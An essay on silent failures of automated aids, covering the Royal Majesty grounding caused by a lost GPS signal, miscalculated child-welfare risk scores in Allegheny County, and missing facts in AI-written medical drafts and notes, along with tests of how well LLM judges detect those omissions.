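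In these experiments, the error rate depended on the kind of failure and on whether the user had seen the aid fail before, so there is no single effect size to apply to today's AI aids. The comparison with unaided people is more informative than any one rate, but it may not apply to today's aids either. A clinician who reviews an AI-written message may have to search a long medical record to find what the message lacks. An unaided clinician would also miss some of those facts, so the unaided students' 3% error rate is probably too low a baseline for that kind of work.

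## The cruise ship that lost its satellite position

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about ten nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The officers thought they were about 17 miles further east. They were relying on a display that had lost its most important input, the satellite position, more than a day earlier but looked the same as before. The students in the flight task, by contrast, could always check gauges that they knew to be right.

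The main account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It relies heavily on what the officers told a Coast Guard inquiry, because the accident happened in international waters and the NTSB had no power to question witnesses itself.

### A cable comes loose

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Its GPS receiver used satellite signals to calculate the ship's position to within about 100 metres. The receiver sent the position to the autopilot, which used it to correct for wind and current. About an hour after departure, the GPS antenna cable on the roof of the bridge separated from the antenna. The cable lay unsecured where crew members sometimes walked, but the investigators couldn't establish whether someone had tripped over it.

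The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. This was a sensible fallback in the 1980s, when the manufacturer, Raytheon, designed the receiver and the GPS satellite system was still incomplete. But the estimate did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. The autopilot kept the estimated position on the planned track while the ship drifted west-southwest at about half a knot, equivalent to steering roughly two degrees off course. Over 33 hours, the error grew to 17 miles.

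The NTSB could time the failure from an automatic log at the back of the bridge, which recorded course and speed from the GPS receiver. The log shows a first interruption at 12:52, a brief recovery at 13:09 and a permanent loss from about 13:11. From then until the ship reached Nantucket, it recorded courses of 197° and 0°, while the ship was heading about 336°. These courses were obviously wrong, but the displays that the officers used to navigate looked normal.

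### What the equipment showed

When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it gave a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" until the signal returned. "DR" stood for dead reckoning. "SOL" stood for "solution" and meant that the receiver had no satellite solution, although a reader could easily think it meant that the receiver had one.

The receiver's screen measured 3 by 3.5 inches. According to *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002), a study of the accident from the crew's point of view, the letters were about one-sixth the size of the position digits. The digits looked the same as before. The receiver was in the chart area behind the main console, where an officer at the console couldn't easily see the screen or hear the chirps. Raytheon had provided a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one.

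The main console, where the officers did most of their work, didn't show the change. It was part of the autopilot system, made by another company, STN Atlas. With each position, the receiver sent a code for the source and a marker for whether the data were valid. After the cable failed, the marker changed to "invalid", but the code still indicated GPS because the industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning. STN Atlas hadn't programmed its system to read the marker. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields, stop sending or repeat the same position.

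The autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed. A second alarm was meant to sound if the ship strayed more than 200 metres from its track, but the autopilot measured that distance from the false GPS position.

Without satellite data, the receiver used heading and speed data to estimate the ship's position, and the false position was plausible enough to pass the autopilot's check. The ship would have been safer if the receiver had not had that data to fall back on. When investigators tested the receiver with no satellite, heading or speed data, its position froze. At the ship's speed of about 20 knots, a frozen position would have been 200 metres wrong within about 20 seconds, and the autopilot's alarm would have gone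 off.

The NTSB called this a "silent" failure. The console gave no warning, but the receiver displayed the loss in small letters that nobody noticed.

### The evidence the officers had

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error and did not provide an independent check on the console.

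The crew had an independent source in Loran-C, which calculates position from radio transmitters on land. The second officer didn't check it because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. That was risky because comparing the two was one of the few ways he could have discovered that the GPS had failed.

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and found Loran-C about one mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because by then the ship was about 14 miles southwest of its track and investigators found no sign that Loran-C was faulty. He may have been protecting himself, or he may have mistakenly remembered making a check that he would normally have made, like the pilots who remembered cues that weren't there. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

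More signs appeared that evening, as the ship approached what the officers thought were the Boston traffic lanes, a marked route that keeps ships clear of the shoals around Nantucket:

| Time on 10 June | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45–19:20 | A radar target where the first buoy of the lanes should have been | The chief officer couldn't identify it by eye because of the setting sun, but assumed it was the right buoy |
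| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights | The lookouts reported them, and the second officer took no action |
| 20:42–20:46 | Radio calls from fishing boats | No confirmed reply |
| By 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| From about 21:45 | Unexpectedly shallow water | The depth alarm was set to zero, so it stayed silent |
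| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | A lookout reported it, and the second officer took no action |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | The second officer took manual control, five minutes before the grounding |

The radar target was probably a buoy marking a wreck, about 15 miles from the one the chief officer expected. By coincidence, the GPS error was then also about 15 miles in nearly the same direction, so the wrong buoy appeared where the electronic map showed the right one. Asaf Degani's *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, an account by a former ship's officer, suggests that this match convinced the chief officer. He had looked for outside evidence, but he accepted what he found without checking the flashing pattern, which would have told the two buoys apart.

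The second officer reported the next buoy without having seen it. He explained that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. The captain then took the reported sighting as independent evidence that the GPS was right, although the report was itself based on the GPS.

The false position made correct warnings look irrelevant. One fisherman told another in Portuguese that the cruise ship was "very wrong", but the calls in English gave only a position and asked the "cruise boat" there to answer. The officer believed he was 17 miles away, so he could reasonably have thought the calls were meant for another ship. The NTSB accepted that it was reasonable for him not to respond.

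The red lights were harder to explain away, because they were on radio towers on Nantucket and ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see them. The second officer had set his radar to a range of six miles, and he would have seen the island if he had doubled it.

### Watchkeeping faults and design faults

The NTSB identified four probable causes: the officers relied too much on the automation, the cruise line hadn't trained them properly, the equipment and its procedures were badly designed, and the second officer ignored signs that the ship was off course. It also blamed weak international standards for training and bridge equipment.

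The NTSB said the officers failed to monitor the receiver's status, compare its position with Loran-C or identify buoys properly. They had come to depend on the autopilot's position alarm, which was supposed to back up the letters on the receiver. In the past, brief interruptions to the GPS signal had made the position jump, which usually set off the alarm. When no alarm sounded on this voyage, they probably saw no reason to suspect a problem.

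The NTSB criticised the brief chirp, the missing external alarm and the lack of any mode indicator on the console. It said STN Atlas should have made its system read the "invalid" marker, and that a systematic analysis of how the combined equipment could fail would probably have revealed these weaknesses. It concluded that the ship probably wouldn't have grounded if the automation had been properly designed around its users.

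Lützhöft and Dekker think the report still puts too much weight on the officers' failings. They point out that it cites research on why people are poor monitors of automation, then criticises the officers for monitoring poorly. They prefer to ask why the officers' actions made sense at the time. The signal failed soon after the harbour pilot left the ship, when the bridge was busy, and the officers had never known the GPS to fail for more than a few minutes. An officer who went to the receiver to plot a position found the numbers they were looking for. The letters were available, but in Lützhöft and Dekker's terms they weren't "observable", because someone would have had to look for them and work out what they meant for the ship's course.

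Their argument about the letters is persuasive. All three watch officers and the captain missed them, which suggests a problem with the display rather than one careless person. The letters had also appeared during the earlier interruptions, so the officers may have learned to ignore them, as the NTSB acknowledged.

The argument is weaker for the second officer's last two hours on watch. Instructions posted on the bridge required officers to call the captain immediately if a navigation mark didn't appear on time. He didn't need to understand the autopilot to follow that rule, yet he told the captain the buoy had appeared when it hadn't. His trust in the GPS helps explain this, but the captain could have investigated if he had known the buoy was missing.

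Lützhöft and Dekker also object to calling the accident a "single-point" failure. One broken connection disabled both the satellite position and the autopilot's check on it, but the ship reached the shoal only because the officers also missed the buoys, the lights and the shallow water.

### Which changes would have helped in time

The NTSB recommended changes to both the equipment and the way officers used it. Some would have revealed the failure almost immediately, and others only when the ship was already far off course:

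| Change | When it could have revealed the problem |
|---|---|
| A loud GPS alarm that continues until someone silences it | At the first interruption, 52 minutes after departure |
| An autopilot that reads the "invalid" marker | At the first interruption |
| No heading or speed data for the GPS receiver's fallback | About 20 seconds after the signal was lost |
| Automatic comparison of GPS and Loran-C | Probably several hours later |
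| Identifying the first buoy by sight | About three hours before the grounding |
| A depth alarm set to the usual 3 metres | Up to 40 minutes before the grounding |

Comparing GPS with Loran-C would have taken longer to reveal the error because the two could normally differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm would need a higher limit to avoid going off constantly. With a limit of two miles and a drift of half a knot, it would have sounded after about four hours, which would still have left more than a day to correct the course. This comparison would also catch failures in which the GPS receiver sends a wrong position marked "valid".

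Better training and watchkeeping might have led an officer to notice the letters or check Loran-C at any point in the voyage, but only if someone decided to look. An alarm would have alerted the officers without that decision, and it would probably have worked. During the earlier interruptions, they responded to the position alarm and had worked out which autopilot setting to use until the signal returned.

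The best immediate fix seems to be making STN Atlas's system read the "invalid" marker. The company had already designed the system to switch to its own estimate when it detected that GPS data were missing, and to highlight the switch on every console and radar display, but the marker didn't trigger this response. The NTSB also asked the standards bodies to create an explicit code for dead-reckoned positions, so that equipment from different makers would interpret them the same way.

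A lasting notice on the console matters even if there is a loud alarm. The watch changed eight times between the loss of the signal and the grounding. If the officer on watch when the signal was lost had silenced an alarm, expecting the signal to return soon, the next officer might never have heard about it. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* (2025) describes a passenger ferry on which alarms warned of a GPS fault just as one officer was handing over to another during a turn. The ship's electronic chart and one of its radars were still estimating its position by dead reckoning.

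## Risk scores computed from faulty data at a child-welfare hotline

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had to seek out the available evidence of their true position. At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an automated aid also lost some of its inputs without any sign on the screen, but the staff could read the records it was missing and had long done so as part of their job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines what the staff did when the aid gave them a wrong score.

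### A score at the end of a call

People call the hotline when they think a child may be in danger. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, but call workers have discretion over reports of neglect and similar concerns. They can recommend an investigation, a home visit to find out whether an investigation is needed, or no further action.

A call worker knows what the caller said and can use a program called ClientView to look up the county's records on the people involved, such as earlier reports and criminal history. There are often many records, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) acknowledges that workers found it hard to review them all efficiently and make sense of them.

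In August 2016, the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For each child, the tool combines more than 100 facts from 21 sources, including child protection records, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and bookings at the county jail. One statistical model estimates the chance that a judge will place the child in care within two years if the county investigates. Another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the case.

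If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation. The worker can recommend closing the case, but only with a supervisor's approval. According to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), the screen shows either the mandatory notice or the score. It doesn't list the facts behind the score.

### Records that came back as zero

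The tool queried the county's databases while the worker was handling the call, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero. For example, the tool could count no jail bookings for a father who had two, although both were still in the database. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the workers didn't know about the fault. The county fixed it on 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the tool's launch.

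The first version of the tool used logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum, x, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In an invented example, each earlier report about a family adds 0.3 to the sum, and everything else comes to −1.9. With three earlier reports, the sum is −1.0 and the probability is 27%. If the query wrongly returns none, the sum is −1.9 and the probability is 13%. Losing a fact with a negative weight would raise the probability instead.

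In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a reanalysis with the same main title as their first paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They recomputed the scores from corrected data and compared them with the displayed scores in 10,946 cases from the tool's first 17 months. The displayed score was too low in 53% of the cases, too high in 24% and correct in only 22%.

In Cheng and Chouldechova's data, most of the errors were small, and the displayed scores were about one point too low on average. But the errors left 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had a flag (69%) without one. Only 41 other cases had a flag they shouldn't have had.

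The lost records are omitted inputs, and they were the main cause of the miscalculated scores. Some scores also changed because information about a case can change after the call. For example, the person first named as the perpetrator may turn out to be the wrong one. The tool didn't lose that information, because nobody had it at the time of the call. The researchers think these changes affected the scores less than the lost records did, but they don't say how many errors came from each cause.

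Even a recomputed score could leave out some of a person's records, because the county sometimes holds them under two identities and the software that matches identities doesn't catch every duplicate.

The failed queries were hard to notice because they returned zero, which is also the correct answer for many families. Fogliato and colleagues describe a more visible fault from the tool's first months, when newborns received a risk score of 0, which isn't on the 1-to-20 scale. The county fixed that fault in about four months.

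### How often workers followed the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues began with cases that had similar displayed scores. If workers had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate whether the scores were right or wrong. They didn't. For displayed scores from 11 to 15:

| Displayed score | Investigated | Accepted for services, if investigated |
|---|---|---|
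| Too low | Almost 60% | More than 50% |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

"Accepted for services" means a social worker visited the family and the county opened a case, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

Workers also rejected some flags, investigating 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

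This is good evidence that workers didn't follow the tool blindly, but weaker evidence that they could tell when a score was wrong. If two families both show a score of 12 and one should have shown a 17, that family has more troubling records. A worker who read the records and never looked at the score would also investigate that family more often.

### What the reanalysis changed

The 2022 reanalysis used a stricter test. It compared cases with the same recomputed score and accounted for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. If understated scores misled workers, the workers would have investigated those cases less often than cases with the same recomputed score and a correct display.

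The table gives results from a version of the analysis that uses percentage points. "Further action" means the county accepted the family for services or reopened an old case.

| Error in the display | Difference in cases investigated | Difference in further action, if investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low | +9.3 | +17.3 |
| Score too high | +2.4 | +4.8 |
| Flag missing | −4.5 | +5.0 |
| Flag shown wrongly | +13.3 | −19.1 |

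Workers investigated cases with understated scores more often. The understatement itself is very unlikely to have caused this. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the fault affected families who were at higher risk than even their recomputed scores indicated, which would also explain why more of them needed further action. The researchers could partly predict the errors from other facts about a case, so the errors weren't random.

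This makes it hard to tell whether the low scores did any harm. Suppose workers would normally investigate 60 out of 100 cases with a certain score, but 75 out of 100 in a group with more worrying circumstances. If understated scores reduced that 75 to 65, the analysis would show workers investigating five more cases than usual, even though the fault had left ten families without an investigation.

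The results for missing flags hint at such an effect. On its own, a missing flag was associated with an investigation rate 4.5 points lower, although the cases that workers did investigate were no less likely to need further action. But 86% of the cases with missing flags also had understated scores, so Fogliato and colleagues add the two effects and find a net increase in investigations. They conclude that workers avoided omission errors.

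High rates of further action don't prove that workers investigated enough of the families affected by the errors. For a case with both errors, the net increase in investigations is about 5 percentage points, while the increase in further action is about 22. When one group of cases turns out to need help so much more often, the county may have been requiring stronger grounds to investigate it. This isn't conclusive, because the average investigated case can be much more serious than a borderline one.

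The county didn't investigate the families whose reports workers closed, although those investigations would have settled the matter. Whether someone reported the family again is a partial substitute. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that, after the tool's introduction, the share of children with no new report within 60 days of a closed one may have fallen slightly. Most of the change was among children aged 4 to 6, for whom the county had also relaxed its rules on home visits, so the tool may not be responsible. Their evaluation covered December 2016 to May 2018, entirely before the fix, so it measured the effect of a tool with faulty inputs.

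The reanalysis narrows the 2020 result for wrongly shown flags. Workers investigated these cases 13 percentage points more often than similar cases without a flag, and fewer of them needed further action. This looks like commission errors, and it is compatible with the earlier finding that workers followed wrong flags less often than flags in general, because a wrong flag may be less persuasive than a right one but still have some effect. However, there were only 41 such cases, and the effect on investigations didn't meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. They describe it as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

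### Whether workers simply ignored the tool

Workers who ignored the scores would not be misled by wrong ones. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), an evaluation of how the county introduced the tool, reports that screeners had mixed confidence in the scores.

Workers' decisions changed when the tool was introduced. In the reanalysis, they investigated 65% of the cases that would have deserved a flag before the launch, and 77% of such cases afterwards. For all other cases, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. There was no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016.

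The cause of the change is less clear. Most cases that should have been flagged weren't, and workers investigated them about as often as those that were. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the unflagged cases still had fairly high scores, or that the tool's arrival made workers pay more attention to families' histories in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of a policy change around the launch, but Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several that accompanied the tool's full introduction, including the new rules on home visits. The rise began in the month of the launch, so these changes probably don't explain all of it.

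The displayed score seems to have had a modest influence. Cheng and Chouldechova compared cases with similar allegations and family members. For experienced workers, each extra point on the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of an investigation. On that estimate, a score that was five points too low would reduce the chance by about four percentage points. This may overstate the score's influence, because workers can also read the records it summarises.

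So workers took the tool into account but did not depend on it heavily, which makes their resistance to wrong scores less surprising than the 2020 paper suggests. The same fault could do more harm at an agency whose staff relied more on the score.

### Whether access to the records made the difference

De-Arteaga and colleagues think an important reason for the good results was that workers could still see the correct records in ClientView. This is plausible, because a worker who sees a low score but finds several earlier reports in ClientView has a concrete reason to disagree. Access to correct information isn't enough on its own, since the students in the flight task also had correct gauges and still missed many events. But the students had to watch for rare events while doing another task, whereas a call worker spends around half an hour on one family and has to reach a decision about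 it.

Workers generated the score after entering the details of the call, so many had probably formed a view by then, which may also have helped.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also wondered whether it mattered that many workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who had screened calls before the launch, with 16 junior workers, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary workers. In cases without a flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct. Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely in general but compensated for understated scores just as well.

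This suggests that workers don't need years of experience without an aid to make up for its errors, at least when they work alongside people who have that experience. It also fits the explanation that access to the records was what mattered, since all three groups had access. But the study can't test that explanation properly because it had no group without access.

Callers may have helped workers correct for the faulty scores as much as the database did. If a teacher describes a child who comes to school hungry every day, the danger is obvious, and the worker may recommend an investigation without opening ClientView. A mistaken score would then have been easy to correct. Cheng and Chouldechova's results support this in part. Among cases with the same displayed score, workers investigated those with understated scores 27 percentage points more often than those with correct scores. The gap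 was 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and facts such as the allegations and the children's ages. The remaining gap could reflect what workers found in the records, but it could also reflect details of the call that the data don't include, such as the caller's tone.

A log of the records each worker opened, like the mouse-click log in the life-support experiments, would help separate these explanations. If the database explains the corrections, workers who opened the affected records should have corrected more scores than those who didn't.

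Workers were much less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated these cases about as often as cases where the same displayed score was correct, or slightly less often. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overstated scores are harder to spot, or that workers would rather investigate a family unnecessarily than miss a child in danger. Both explanations could be true. One worrying record can show that a low score is wrong, but a worker who finds nothing worrying in a case with a high score may assume that the score reflects something they haven't seen.

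### Correcting cases without finding the fault

The workers made up for many of the wrong scores without discovering that the tool had a fault. The county had safeguards. Before the launch, researchers scored the same historical cases on two systems to check that the results matched, but this would not necessarily reveal a fault in live queries. After the launch, managers reviewed monthly quality reports, and the county added a way for workers to report scores that seemed wrong.

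A worker who disagrees with a score has little reason to suspect a broken query. The score is a forecast, and the worker knows things the tool was never meant to use, so some disagreement is normal. Independent researchers using the county's data found that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, Medical Xpress reported in April 2022. With so much ordinary disagreement, a few thousand extra cases might not stand out.

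Unreported corrections can help hide a fault, because they prevent some of the bad outcomes that would have exposed it. Each month, an agency could compare a small sample of live scores with scores that staff calculate by hand from the records. This would take some work, but it wouldn't depend on call workers recognising a pattern across different families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. "Jail bookings: 0" would have looked odd beside a record of two bookings. But they warn that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which would have made the fault more dangerous.

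The fault could also mislead anyone auditing the workers' decisions. Among cases with the same displayed score, workers investigated those involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those involving white children, which could easily be taken as evidence that workers treated Black families more harshly. But white children were more likely to have overstated scores, and when Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the errors, the gap shrank to 0.2 points. The smaller gap doesn't show that the system as a whole was fair, since the records behind the scores may reflect racial bias.

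### Overrides in other workplaces

All of these findings come from one county, and the researchers couldn't choose which families received a wrong score. Assigning wrong scores on purpose would be unethical. The studies show that trained staff can compensate for many wrong scores in real and serious cases, but not how well staff elsewhere would do, especially with a heavier workload or without access to the records.

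Research on overrides in other fields is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite work in which shop managers improved on automated stock orders because they knew about factors the software left out, such as the cost of handling products in the store. They also cite evidence that overrides can make results worse. After a field experiment with merchants in the car industry, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) suggested that companies should reconsider how much freedom managers have to overrule such tools. People may give too much weight to information that the software lacks.

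The closest comparison comes from Maryland courts, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low. The call workers did the reverse, resisting low scores more than high ones. People may look harder for a mistake when following it would lead to the outcome they most want to avoid.

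## Missing facts in AI-written medical messages and notes

The call workers in Allegheny County could check a doubtful score against the records behind it. Doctors who use AI to write have a harder comparison to make, because the fault may be a sentence missing from a page of prose. If a patient mentions an allergy and the note omits it, the rest of the note still reads well. The doctor who signs the note is the main safeguard, but a clinic can also use an LLM judge to compare the note with a transcript of the conversation.

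### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

When a patient messages a clinic online, a language model can draft the reply for a doctor to edit, send or discard. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which had serious flaws.

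One of these had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The remaining two lacked an urgent warning, one for a patient with signs of a possible blood clot and one for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft about the child offered general advice about stomach viruses.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each flaw, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts. On average, each doctor missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet doctors sent only 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). So in roughly a quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left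 the flaw in, and a hospital would have been wrong to take the edit as proof of careful review.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That is plausible, but all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't rule out that some would have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without one.

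Doctors in real clinics seem much less willing to send a draft unedited. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In other pilots, they used 12% or 20% of drafts in any form. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use and a near-universal need for edits. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a doctor who discards a draft for being too long or too gushing never has to find out what it lacks. The pilots therefore don't show that doctors notice missing advice in the drafts they keep.

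### Absent facts and wrong facts

Research on omission neglect gives some reason to expect that doctors will overlook missing facts more often than wrong ones. A doctor can notice a missing dose only by remembering it or searching the source, because there is no figure on the page to doubt, as there is when the dose is wrong. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests for much the same reason that missing facts may be particularly hard to identify.

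Biro and colleagues found no such gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as doctors catching about a quarter to a third of both the wrong statements and the missing warnings. But the study was far too small to rule out a gap. With 20 doctors and two drafts of each kind, there were only 40 chances to catch each kind of error. Even if those chances were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points.

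The missing warnings also came with wrong statements. If a reply attributes ketoacidosis symptoms to a stomach bug, a doctor can object to that explanation without first noticing that a warning is missing. A note that only leaves out an allergy contains no such error to object to.

Other studies measured how many missing facts people find, but not how many wrong facts they would find in the same texts. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE* that, in 75 reviews of AI-written medical summaries, clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the missing facts. Fox and colleagues treat this figure as an optimistic upper limit because the clinicians had the source document beside them. Fox and colleagues also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists looked for words missing from radiology reports. The radiologists found 61.8% on average, with individuals ranging from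 42% to 92%. That task was easier because a reader could detect the gap from the report alone, for example when a measurement was missing its unit.

Review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But many speech recognition mistakes appear as odd words, so review may not work as well on fluent text with a missing fact.

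In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, 44% of the 141 who used AI note-taking said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant. GPs could report only the errors they noticed, so these figures exclude any missing facts they overlooked.

Doctors seem to overlook a large share of both omitted and altered facts, but nobody has directly tested whether omissions are harder to notice. Such a test would give different doctors the same note, with the same fact deleted for some and altered for others.

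### How often AI notes lack a fact

An ambient scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Fox and colleagues report that missing facts were the most common kind of error in three published audits of such programs, making up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. The share of notes affected is much less certain. Bedi and colleagues cite rates of missing content from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in an evaluation of whole patient encounters.

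Some of that spread must come from differences between products and patients, but a good deal comes from the definition of a missing fact. A note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation, so a fact counts as missing only if it belonged in the note. If a patient says her knee hurts on the stairs at her sister's house, the pain on stairs probably belongs in the note, but the location probably doesn't.

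*One note in three*, a companion study by Fox and colleagues, shows how much the results depend on what counts as worth reporting. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models search the resulting 565 notes for failures. A separate panel of models then decided which alleged failures were real. The panel confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of the notes and at least one missing fact in 15.4% (87 notes). When the researchers varied the instructions on what to report, the share of notes with something to report ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%.

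Under a strict standard, claims that a fact is missing are also harder to confirm than other claims. The panel confirmed 32.2% of alleged wrong doses but only 6.1% of alleged missing facts. It can check a dose by comparing two numbers. To confirm that a fact is missing, it has to agree that the fact mattered and then establish that the note doesn't mention it anywhere, perhaps in different words. When Fox and colleagues looked at 40 of the rejected claims, they found that a quarter depended on a mention elsewhere in the note. They think their strict count of missing facts is probably too low.

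Fox and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The scribe company that ran the study published both figures.

Doctors leave things out too. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of practice consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in ways the models classed as material, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, over half of the discrepancies were missing facts. The models applied a demanding standard, so the 100% rate reflects that standard at least as much as the doctors' work. Still, the audit is a reason not to assume that a note would have been complete if a human had written it. It also undermines the usual way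 of scoring an AI-written note, which is to compare it with a doctor's.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

To test LLM judges, Fox and colleagues needed notes known to lack a particular fact. They built these notes from consultations with actors, simulated encounters and invented cases, none of which involved real patients.

For each consultation, a model first listed the facts in the transcript, with a supporting quotation for each. It was not shown a note at this stage. The list was then checked for facts that the transcript didn't support, for trivia or important gaps, and for information that could only have come from outside the transcript. To test the method, the researchers applied it to consultations whose human writers had already written down the facts, and it recovered 646 of those 650 facts.

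Next, the researchers repaired the note for each consultation until it covered everything on the list. They then made copies of these clean notes, each with one change. In 298 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added something false or altered something true. They paired each copy with its clean original.

Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared more than once in the clinical notes. A doctor may record a finding under "examination" and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also built notes that deliberately kept either a fragment of the deleted statement or a full restatement elsewhere.

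They also graded each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral. At first, two leading models hardly agreed on the grades, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). With written criteria, two graders reached 0.66, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about which missing facts are dangerous.

### What the judges caught

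Fox and colleagues first gave the judges an advantage that no clinic has, by scoring both notes in a pair and checking whether the flawed one scored lower. If W is the number of pairs where it did, T the number of ties and N the total, the result is

(W + T/2) / N

In pairs where one note had a fact removed, one typical judge, which scored notes from 0 to 10, gave the flawed note a lower score 27% of the time and gave both notes the same score 63% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

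The researchers tested eight versions of the judge, all using the same GPT-family model. The versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on notes with added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on notes with a missing fact.

A clinic has only the one note and no clean copy, so what matters there is how often the judge flags flawed notes compared with sound ones:

| Judge | Detection rate for missing facts | False-alarm rate |
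|---|---|---|
| Checks accuracy, answers yes or no, asked once | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checks accuracy and completeness, answers yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Checks accuracy and completeness, gives a score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second judge catches the most but also flags nearly a third of perfect notes. The other two perform about the same as flagging notes at random.

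These results come from judges deliberately set up to use little compute, which had to answer briefly without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues ran a scored judge once per note on a Gemini model whose reasoning can't be switched off completely, it detected 19.9% of the notes with missing facts at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a modest but usable result. On the paired measure, it still scored much higher for present content (0.96) than for absent content (0.68). The claim that judges are much worse at detecting absences therefore looks more robust than the claim that they catch almost nothing, which depends on the model and its settings.

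### Remedies that didn't help much

Telling the judge to look for missing facts raised both detection and false alarms. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no made the judge flag fewer notes, but did not make it much better at telling flawed notes from sound ones. Combining eight answers helped a little on the paired measure.

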